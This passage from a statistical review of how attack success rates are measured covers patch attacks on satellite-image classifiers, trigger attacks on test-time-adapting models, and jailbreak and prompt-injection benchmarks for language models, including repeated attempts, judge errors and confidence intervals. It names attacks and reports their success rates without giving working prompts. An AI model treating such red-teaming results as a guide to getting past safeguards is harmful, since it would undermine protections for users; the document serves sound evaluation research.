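Testers can also vary the conditions by damaging images. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) does this with classifiers that keep adjusting to the images they receive. The attacker submits altered images so that the adjusted classifier gives a chosen label to any other image with a particular trigger pattern.

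The tests on small images use 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, for a total of 75 conditions. A tester can apply every corruption to the same source images, and so compare types of corruption without changing the subjects. With a wave-like trigger and TENT, a common adjustment method, the attack success rate was 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

An average near 90% could mean that the attack works about equally well in all 75 conditions, or that it always works in 60 of them and succeeds half the time in the other 15. A rate for each type of corruption would distinguish the two.

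The corresponding ASR was 66.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 96.8% on ImageNet-C. But the ImageNet-C test used only the middle severity and a larger network, so the two tests differ in more than the dataset.

### Scene size and land use

Several factors also change together in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018), where Czaja, Fendley and colleagues attacked a classifier that assigns satellite images one of 63 fairly fine land-use labels, such as helipad, hospital and stadium. They digitally placed a square patch in the centre of 66 scenes, each with at least eight images taken at different times. They computed the patch from one or four of these images and measured targeted success across the whole sequence.

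| Side of the patch | Computed from one image | Computed from four images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.9% | 31.3% |
| 40 m | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| 50 m | 19.2% | 53.1% |

With the largest patch and four images, success varied a lot between labels, and the attack failed on stadiums, shopping malls and amusement parks. These places are large, and the classifier resizes every image to 229 pixels square, so a 50-metre patch is about 46 pixels wide in a scene 250 metres across but only 11 in a scene a kilometre across. Czaja and colleagues suggest that the attack fails on large scenes because it can change fewer pixels. The table supports this, since larger patches worked better on the same scenes.

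But stadiums may also be harder to disguise for reasons unrelated to size, such as their distinctive shape. An example with invented success rates shows why the data can't settle the question:

| Label | Scene 250 m across | Scene 1 km across |
|---|---|---|
| Helipad | 60% | no images |
| Stadium | no images | 10% |

If the attack would succeed on 15% of large helipad scenes and 55% of small stadium scenes, scene size explains most of the 50-point gap. If those two rates were swapped, the label would explain most of it. More images of small helipad scenes and large stadium scenes would make the 60% and 10% estimates more precise, but would provide no data on large helipad scenes or small stadium scenes. Any statistical adjustment that estimates the missing rates must assume something about how size and label combine.

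A crossed design would include both labels at both sizes. If real scenes don't come in both sizes, the tester can scale the patch instead. A 50-metre patch in a scene 500 metres across covers as many pixels as a 30-metre patch in a scene 300 metres across, so the three patch sizes already allow some comparisons between labels at an equal pixel count. But with 66 scenes and 63 possible labels, few labels can have enough scenes for a reliable comparison.

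## Repeated attempts and automated judges in language-model tests

An image classifier normally gives the same label each time it receives the same file, and the tester only has to compare that label with the correct one. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. A judge, usually another program, must then decide whether the answer counts as a successful attack. The ASR therefore also depends on the number of tries and on the judge's mistakes.

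Most of the tests below involve one of two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to comply with a harmful request that it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model processes for a user, such as an email or a web page.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always make a model's answers identical. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting. The exact-match rate between runs was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

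### Success within K attempts

Suppose each attempt on request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. All $K$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p_i)^K$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p_i)^K$. ASR@K is the average of this over the $n$ requests:

$$\text{ASR@}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

The average success rate of a single attempt isn't enough to calculate it. In both populations below, 1% of single attempts succeed.

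| Population | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has $p$ = 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| A tenth have $p$ = 0.1, the rest 0 | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |

In the second population, more attempts soon stop helping because the attack has already succeeded on every request where it can. For a given average $p$, ASR@K is highest when all requests are equally easy, so applying the formula to the average gives an upper limit on ASR@K if the attempts are independent.

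A tester who has made $M$ attempts on each request can estimate ASR@K for any smaller $K$ from the same results. If $s_i$ of the attempts on request $i$ succeeded, the chance that $K$ attempts picked at random from the $M$ include a success is

$$1 - \binom{M-s_i}{K}\Big/\binom{M}{K}$$

A request with one success in 100 attempts contributes 10% to ASR@10. Predicting ASR for more than $M$ attempts requires assumptions about requests that never succeeded. For example, a request with $p$ = 0.003 has a 74% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of at least one in 1,000. The Beta distributions that Feng and colleagues fit are one way to make such a prediction, but its accuracy depends on how well the distribution describes the hardest requests.

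### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of attack success rates for three different numbers of attempts. Willison (2025) transcribed the values in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The last two columns give the rates we would expect if attempts were independent and all test cases were equally easy.

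| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Expected at 10 | Expected at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53% | over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 58% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% | over 99% |

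Every model did better than expected at 10 and 100 attempts, as we would see if some cases were much harder than others. For Opus 4.5, if an attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time on 63% of the cases and never on the rest, the rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, close to all three reported figures. Many other distributions would fit three points, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the cases were safe.

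The Opus 4.5 figures that VentureBeat reported as coding results actually come from a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). Anthropic's system card for the model, its published safety report, lists the results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts under that benchmark. The security company Gray Swan built ART from attacks submitted in a public competition, keeping those that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also attributes the three figures to a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks.

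Attack success rates were much lower in the separate coding test. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, the rate was 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200. Without it, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The coding test used Shade, a Gray Swan program that adapts its attacks to the model's responses. Its attempts are therefore not independent, and the formula for ASR@K does not hold exactly. If the attacker learns from its failures, attempt 150 may be more likely to succeed than attempt 1, and the rate can rise faster than the formula predicts. The rate rises more slowly if the attacker keeps trying small variations of one ineffective attack. A flattening curve could mean that the remaining cases are hard or that the attacker has stopped producing new kinds of attack.

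Even the rate for one attempt is ambiguous. In the card's computer-use test, where the model operates a graphical interface, Opus 4.5 without extended thinking scored 0.71% at one attempt and 28.6% at 200. Anthropic reports in a later card that this test has 14 scenarios, and 28.6% matches 4 out of 14. A single attempt at each scenario could only give 0%, 7.1%, 14.3% and so on, so the 0.71% must be an average over many attempts. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, this average may be higher than the success rate of a first attempt.

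Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, labels the two measures more clearly. It gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. These results are for the model with thinking and without extra safeguards. The last column is again calculated as if attempts were independent and all scenarios were equally easy.

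| Test and model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Expected scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |

For Opus 5 in computer use, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The success rate was therefore 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. Some of this clustering may come from the attacker repeating what had already worked, but a ninefold gap is hard to explain without large differences between scenarios.

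The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a program that checks incoming material for hidden instructions, the share of coding attempts that succeeded against Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Chance is a likely explanation, because one success in 200 attempts is enough to add a scenario to the count.

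These curves are hard to compare between cards. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 coding attempts, yet attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The model may have become weaker, but the attacker or the scenarios may also have changed, since Gray Swan designed Shade to keep improving. In a graphical interface, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

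Anthropic has since retired ART because its models were close to the best possible score. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all cases were equally easy and attempts were independent, Sol's rate within 15 attempts would be about 38%. Anthropic tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

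The success rate from a test that allows many attempts isn't always an ASR@K. In Anthropic's browser test, an attacker gets 100 attempts per environment, but the 8.0% reported for Opus 4.5 is the share of encountered attacks that succeeded. The share of environments with at least one success could be much higher.

### When every verdict must agree

Monteuuis and colleagues propose the opposite rule, counting a prompt as a success only if all $k$ repetitions succeed. If the repetitions are independent, the expected rate is the average of $p_i^k$, which falls as $k$ grows. The populations in this table all have an average success rate of 50%, and each request gets ten attempts.

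| Population | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every $p$ is 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| $p$ spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| Half 1, half 0 | 50% | 50% |

The first rule suits a threat where one harmful answer is enough. The second suits an attacker who needs a prompt that works every time, for example because many other people will use it. If a paper reports "ASR over ten attempts" without naming the rule, the result for the first row could be either 99.9% or 0.1%.

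*The Great Pretender* used four attacks, five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two judges, with five random seeds per attack. As the required number of harmful verdicts rose from one to ten, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. For the attack PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

Most of this fall seems to come from the judge. At a judge temperature of zero, the ASR was the same for one verdict and for ten. If the target model had written a new answer for each verdict, some answers would probably have been harmless and the rate would still have fallen. The test therefore shows how consistently the judge rates an answer and provides little evidence on how reliably the attack produces a harmful one. Under the ten-verdict rule, raising the judge temperature from 0 to 1 cut the ASR of the Crescendo attack from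 86% to 32%. The paper's summary wrongly describes this 54-point fall as an increase, stating that a higher judge temperature inflates the ASR by up to 54 points.

Success rates differed between seeds by at most 20 percentage points for most combinations, but by 50 for one. Monteuuis and colleagues attribute part of this variation to using only ten prompts, but their appendix reports 1,000 prompts and 5,000 prompt-seed pairs. Their quoted rates, such as 96%, 80%, 86% and 32%, are all multiples of 2%, as we would expect from 50 pairs. If they used 50 pairs but calculated their confidence intervals for 5,000, the intervals are about ten times too narrow.

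### Equal budgets

In Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the starting point is the estimand. For a jailbreak test, it depends on which requests are of interest, what counts as success, what the attacker may do, and how the tester combines several attempts into one result. Two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions:

- Conceptual coherence: the estimands themselves are worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.
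- Measurement validity: each ASR is a good measurement of its estimand. A test can fail this condition through unsuitable requests or a bad judge, however many requests it includes.

One published comparison fails the first condition. It reported an ASR of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for one called GCG, both against Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. With 392 independent answers, even a request with $p$ = 0.01 has a 98% chance of at least one success. The figures therefore can't show which attack is better per attempt.

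To find out what the extra answers contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models. They tried 49 settings, including different temperatures, and collected 49 answers to each request at each setting. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success (ASR@49) rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success, while many others became less likely to succeed. These changes hardly affected the average $p$, but they changed its distribution in a way that raises ASR@49 under the formula.

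Repeating a plain request can therefore work almost as often as an elaborate attack. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study that used these requests had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. A fair baseline for an attack with 50 attempts is the plain request repeated 50 times.

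In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 attacks the same maximum number of answers from the target model. They chose this budget because every attack has to query the target, and outsiders can count queries but can't measure the computing power a closed model uses. Testing on each request stopped at the first success. The table compares two of the attacks on 200 requests.

| Target model | Answers allowed | TAP | BoN |
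|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 85.0% | 54.5% |
| Average of five models | 100 | 70.3% | 81.3% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP is ahead with five answers and BoN is ahead with 100. BoN's lead is nine requests out of 200, about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. It is therefore less certain than TAP's lead with five answers. The order also depends on the target, since TAP is far ahead on GPT-4o even with 100 answers.

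TAP and BoN use different amounts of computation to get the same number of answers, because TAP also calls a second language model and BoN does not. He et al. count those calls separately. They recommend reporting the ASR at every budget up to the maximum, so that readers can use the budget that fits the attacker they have in mind.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger reversal on the model Vicuna-7B. At first, an attack called Rewriting had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for DeepInception. After changes that allowed each attack up to five answers per request, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. But Rewriting had also gone from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may explain only part of its fall. DeepInception's rise is easier to interpret. If all requests had been equally easy and the answers independent, five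 tries would have raised its rate to 85% rather than 66%, so the requests probably differed in difficulty.

### Eight attacks and three judges

The same paper tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests per model. Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges:

- Keyword matching counts a success if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A classifier, trained on human preferences between answers, gives each answer a risk score and counts a success above 0.5.
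- The language model Qwen3-30B follows the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark. It decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r$ = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates its specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5.

The score under the StrongREJECT rules is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

and a score above 0.5 is a success. An answer rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and passes, while one rated 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails. The table gives averages over the three target models.

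| Attack | Final answers per request | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| ICA | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
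| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The attack in the first row ranks first by keyword matching and last when Qwen3-30B is the judge. Sampling error can't explain a gap of 93 points. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request into English. Keyword matching counts these answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, but they give the attacker nothing useful.

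No judge is the strictest on every attack. The classifier is much more lenient than Qwen3-30B on the first attack but stricter on DeepInception, where it finds no successes. PAP ranks first when judged by Qwen3-30B and seventh when judged by keyword matching. Qwen3-30B also helped to run the PAP and PAIR attacks, so its verdicts on them are not fully independent. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check Qwen3-30B's accuracy against human labels, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from errors and how much from different definitions of success.

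The choice of judge matters even more when requests are repeated. In another experiment, the researchers sent each of the 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, the ASR had been 0% by all three judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers estimated it at about 42% from an informal reading.

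A judge can produce a high ASR@K even when no answer is harmful. If it mislabels each harmless answer as harmful with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ answers is $1-(1-f)^K$. With $f$ = 1% and 50 answers, this is 39.5%. With $f$ = 0.7% and 100 answers, it is 50%, the same as the rate measured for Qwen3-30B. The informal reading suggests that most of those successes were real, but a judge error rate of 0.7% could have produced the same figure on its own.

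### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR for single attempts is

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

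In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

| System | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | True rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 50% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 50% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

System B looks 14 points less safe, although the attack succeeds equally often on both systems. Using the same judge for both doesn't prevent this error, and neither does showing that the judge's overall accuracy is the same on both.

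Real judges do make more errors on some systems than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often scored a harmless behaviour of Claude 2.1 as a successful attack but seldom made that mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so which model looked safer depended on the judge. A judge's errors can also differ between attacks, as the translated requests show.

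Solving the equation for $\alpha$ gives a correction:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For A, this is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50%, and for B, (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50%. The tester needs separate error rates for each combination of model and attack, so people must label a sample of answers from each combination.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. For system A, the ASR from 1,000 independent answers has a standard error of 1.6 points. Dividing by 0.60 raises it to 2.6. If the tester also estimates the two error rates from 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the standard error of $\hat{\alpha}$ grows to about 5.4 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels, so judging thousands more answers automatically would hardly reduce it.

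The correction is nearly useless when the judge is poor. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR 0.45, dividing by their difference multiplies the standard error by ten. Such judges may be common, since Monteuuis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schwinn and colleagues in which language-model judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on adversarial tests. The formula can also give an impossible $\hat{\alpha}$ below zero, as it does with an FPR of 16% and an ASR of 10%. This means the sample was unusual or the FPR doesn't apply to these answers.

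The human labels also need a clear definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the earlier study had listed as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering clearly broke the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. Even a judge that perfectly detects whether the model answered would count answers to the last two as successes, and the formula can't correct for requests that don't belong in the test.

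The correction also applies only to single attempts. For ASR@K, the judge marks each answer to request $i$ as a success with probability $q_i = \text{TPR}\cdot p_i + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p_i)$, and the measured rate is the average of $1-(1-q_i)^K$ over requests if the judge's errors are independent. Take the earlier population, in which a tenth of requests have $p$ = 0.1 and the rest have zero, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01. The true ASR@100 is 10%, but the measured one is 67%. Putting 67% into the single-attempt formula gives 74%, which is further from the true 10%. A tester who keeps every answer can instead have people check the apparent successes, starting with requests that had only one or two in 100 attempts.

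## Computing the error bar

An error bar estimates how much an attack success rate (ASR) would change if somebody repeated the test. A repeat could use the same images with new random starts, new images, another street on another day, or a freshly trained copy of the model. Each would change the rate by a different amount, so the tester has to pick one kind of repeat before calculating the error bar.

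### What to resample

The choice of repeat determines the unit that the calculation treats as independently drawn.

| Would the rate hold for... | Unit to resample | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| new attempts on the same inputs? | Attempt | At least two attempts per input |
| new inputs of the same kind? | Image or request, with all its attempts | Many inputs |
| new scenes, objects or days? | Scene, object or day, with all its frames | Several scenes, objects or days |
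| a retrained model? | Training run | Several trained models |

Resampling scenes also covers the variation between frames, because each scene brings its own frames, but resampling frames doesn't capture the variation between scenes. If the test has only one unit of the relevant kind, the variation between units can't be estimated from it. In the experiment described earlier, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten training seeds, which couldn't have been detected by training only one network. Even the average of those ten networks has a standard error of about 9 points.

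When the tester chose the conditions on purpose, such as distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, it is better to keep them fixed and give each one its own rate and error bar. They aren't a random sample, so resampling them would produce a spread with no clear meaning.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes a similar distinction for language models. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test's questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all questions of that kind. The usual standard error is appropriate for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence is inconclusive about whether they differ on other questions.

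For an ASR on a fixed set of inputs, the tester needs only the noise between attempts. With $k$ attempts on each of $n$ inputs and a measured rate $\hat p_i$ on input $i$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{these inputs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{k-1}}$$

To compute the error bar for new inputs, the tester divides the standard deviation of the $n$ values of $\hat p_i$ by $\sqrt n$. Miller warns against pooling all $nk$ answers, since repeated answers to the same question form a cluster.

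### A rate from independent inputs

With one attempt on each input, the textbook 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus about two standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. It relies on the fact that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve (the central limit theorem). It also calculates the spread from the measured rate, which makes it unreliable when that rate is near 0 or 1. If an attack fails on all 20 inputs, $\hat p$ and the standard error are both 0, so the interval contains only 0, which would mean that the attack never works.

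The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards. For every possible true rate, it calculates the standard error that this true rate would produce, and it keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the measured one. Solving for the two end points gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. Suppose an attack succeeds on 25 of 50 images:

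1. $z^2$ is 3.84, so $z^2/2n$ is 0.0384 and the middle of the numerator is 0.5384.
2. The square root is $\sqrt{0.005 + 0.000384} = 0.0734$, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.1438.
3. The denominator is 1.0768, so the limits are 0.3946/1.0768 = 36.6% and 0.6822/1.0768 = 63.4%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a result this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance. For 0 successes in 20, that means solving $(1-p)^{20} = 0.025$, which gives $p$ = 16.8%. A tester who has seen 20 failures in a row therefore can't rule out an attack that works one time in six. (Some testers put the whole 5% at the upper end, since the rate can't be below zero, and get 13.9%.)

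| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 25 of 50 | 36.1% to 63.9% | 36.6% to 63.4% | 35.5% to 64.5% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 46.9% to 53.1% | 46.9% to 53.1% |

With 1,000 inputs and a rate near 50%, the choice of interval makes no visible difference, but it matters a lot when a strong defence is tested on few inputs. If the true ASR is 5%, a test on 20 inputs has a 36% chance of producing no successes. The Wald interval then has zero width and excludes the true rate. Across all possible outcomes, this nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time.

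Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured such failures by simulation. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests of each at four sizes from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The 95% Wald interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the test's own results, also contained the true rate less often than their stated level. Wilson intervals came close to the stated level at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

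A simple Bayesian interval did about as well as Wilson's. It starts by treating every true rate as equally plausible. After $S$ successes in $n$ inputs, the distribution for the true rate is a Beta with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$, and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 0 successes in 20 inputs, the interval runs from 0.1% to 16.1%.

Miller had recommended the central limit theorem a few months earlier, but for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of questions. They see no reason to look for the exact size at which it becomes safe, since the alternatives are as easy to compute and do no worse on large tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also favours the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results, based on separate simulations of tests with 15 to 100 items. So there is little reason to use anything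 else for a single ASR from independent inputs.

### Scenes, videos and related requests

None of these intervals accounts for clustering. In an invented test with ten scenes of five frames each, a patch fools the model in 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 frames. The total is again 25 of 50, so a tester who treated the frames as independent would again report an interval of 36.6% to 63.4%.

Clustered standard errors, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, add up the results within each cluster before squaring. Write $s_i$ for the result on frame $i$ (1 or 0) and $\bar s$ for the overall rate. Then

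$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

where $c$ runs over the clusters. A scene with five successes contributes 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 to the inner sum, and one with no successes contributes −2.5. The ten squares add up to 42.5, so the standard error is √42.5/50, or 13.0 points. The usual formula gives 7.1. If frames in the same scene were unrelated, their deviations would tend to cancel in the inner sum and the two formulas would roughly agree. Miller found a case close to this in RACE-H, a reading test, where clustering made the standard error only 1.10 times as large.

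With only ten scenes, the interval needs two more corrections. Multiplying by √(10/9) raises the standard error to 13.7 points, and the 1.96 should be replaced with 2.26, the value from Student's t distribution for ten clusters. The interval then runs from 19% to 81%. When all clusters are the same size, a tester can check this result by treating the ten scene rates as ten measurements and ignoring the frames, which gives the same interval.

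The bootstrap can handle clusters too, as long as it keeps each one whole:

1. Put all the frames of a scene, with their results, in one bundle.
2. Draw ten bundles at random from the ten, returning each one before the next draw. Some scenes will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate the ASR over all the frames drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 rates and take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

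For language models, a bundle is one request with all its attempts and rewordings. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for tool-using language models, resamples whole episodes, or tasks when several attacks share one. For Yuan and Zhang's rendered scenes, a bundle is one scene with all its views, and the bootstrap should resample the object scenes and driving scenes separately.

In the ten-scene example, the bootstrap gives roughly 25% to 75%. This is narrower than the 19% to 81% from the t distribution because the bootstrap leaves out both corrections for small numbers. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, which here means 100 scenes. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling or the quantity is complicated, as is often the case in attack tests. The error-bar formulas are awkward for ASR@K, for a rate corrected for judge errors, and for an ASR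 whose denominator changes with each draw, while the bootstrap needs only a program that computes the rate.

Clustered standard errors also become unreliable when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate reached the stated coverage at all sizes. That model had an advantage because they had generated the data from it, but the result is still good evidence that a tester with a handful of scenes shouldn't trust the clustered formula alone.

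### Two attacks on the same inputs

Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 images and attack B on 50. Their Wilson intervals are 50.2% to 69.1% and 40.4% to 59.6%. These intervals overlap, but that doesn't mean the attacks can't be told apart. If both attacks used the same images, the tester also knows on which images only one succeeded, and can use that to compare them.

Images on which both succeed or both fail cancel out of the comparison. If A alone succeeds on $b$ images and B alone on $c$, the difference between the rates is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

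$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

All three rows below have the same totals, 60 for A and 50 for B.

| Both succeed | A only | B only | Difference, 95% interval (points) | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 20 | −3.7 to 23.7 | 0.16 |
| 45 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 to 18.5 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 4.1 to 15.9 | 0.001 |

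With 30 shared successes, the attacks agree no more often than they would by chance, so pairing gives the same interval as using two separate sets of images. The more often the attacks agree, the narrower the interval. Miller expects some agreement even between unrelated language models and calls the gain from pairing "free".

McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If the attacks were equally strong, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour A or B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then be 4.1%. This exact version of the test tends to be too cautious in small samples, so the table uses the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 2.7%. Arawjo recommends mid-p for fewer than 100 items.

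For the interval, Arawjo recommends a correction by Bonett and Price, which adds one to $b$, one to $c$ and two to $n$. In the middle row it gives 1.0 to 18.6 points, close to the plain formula's result, but it helps when disagreements are rare. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett-Price interval had better coverage in the worst cases than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired results, and it took much less computing time.

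Pairing doesn't remove clustering. If the 100 images are frames from ten videos, McNemar's test will treat 20 disagreements as 20 independent observations when there may be only three or four. The tester can instead compute the difference between A and B within each video and apply the clustered formula, or the bootstrap over videos, to those differences. When the same attack is tested on two models, only the images that both models label correctly before the attack can form pairs.

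### Hundreds of classes or conditions

Separate intervals for 1,000 classes with 50 images each would be wide, and the most extreme rates would owe much to luck. A multilevel model estimates all the classes together and pulls each rate towards the average, more strongly when the class has few images. A simplified version shows how it works. Let $\mu$ be the average over all classes, $\tau$ the standard deviation of their true rates, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single result. For class $g$, with $n_g$ images and a measured rate $\hat p_g$,

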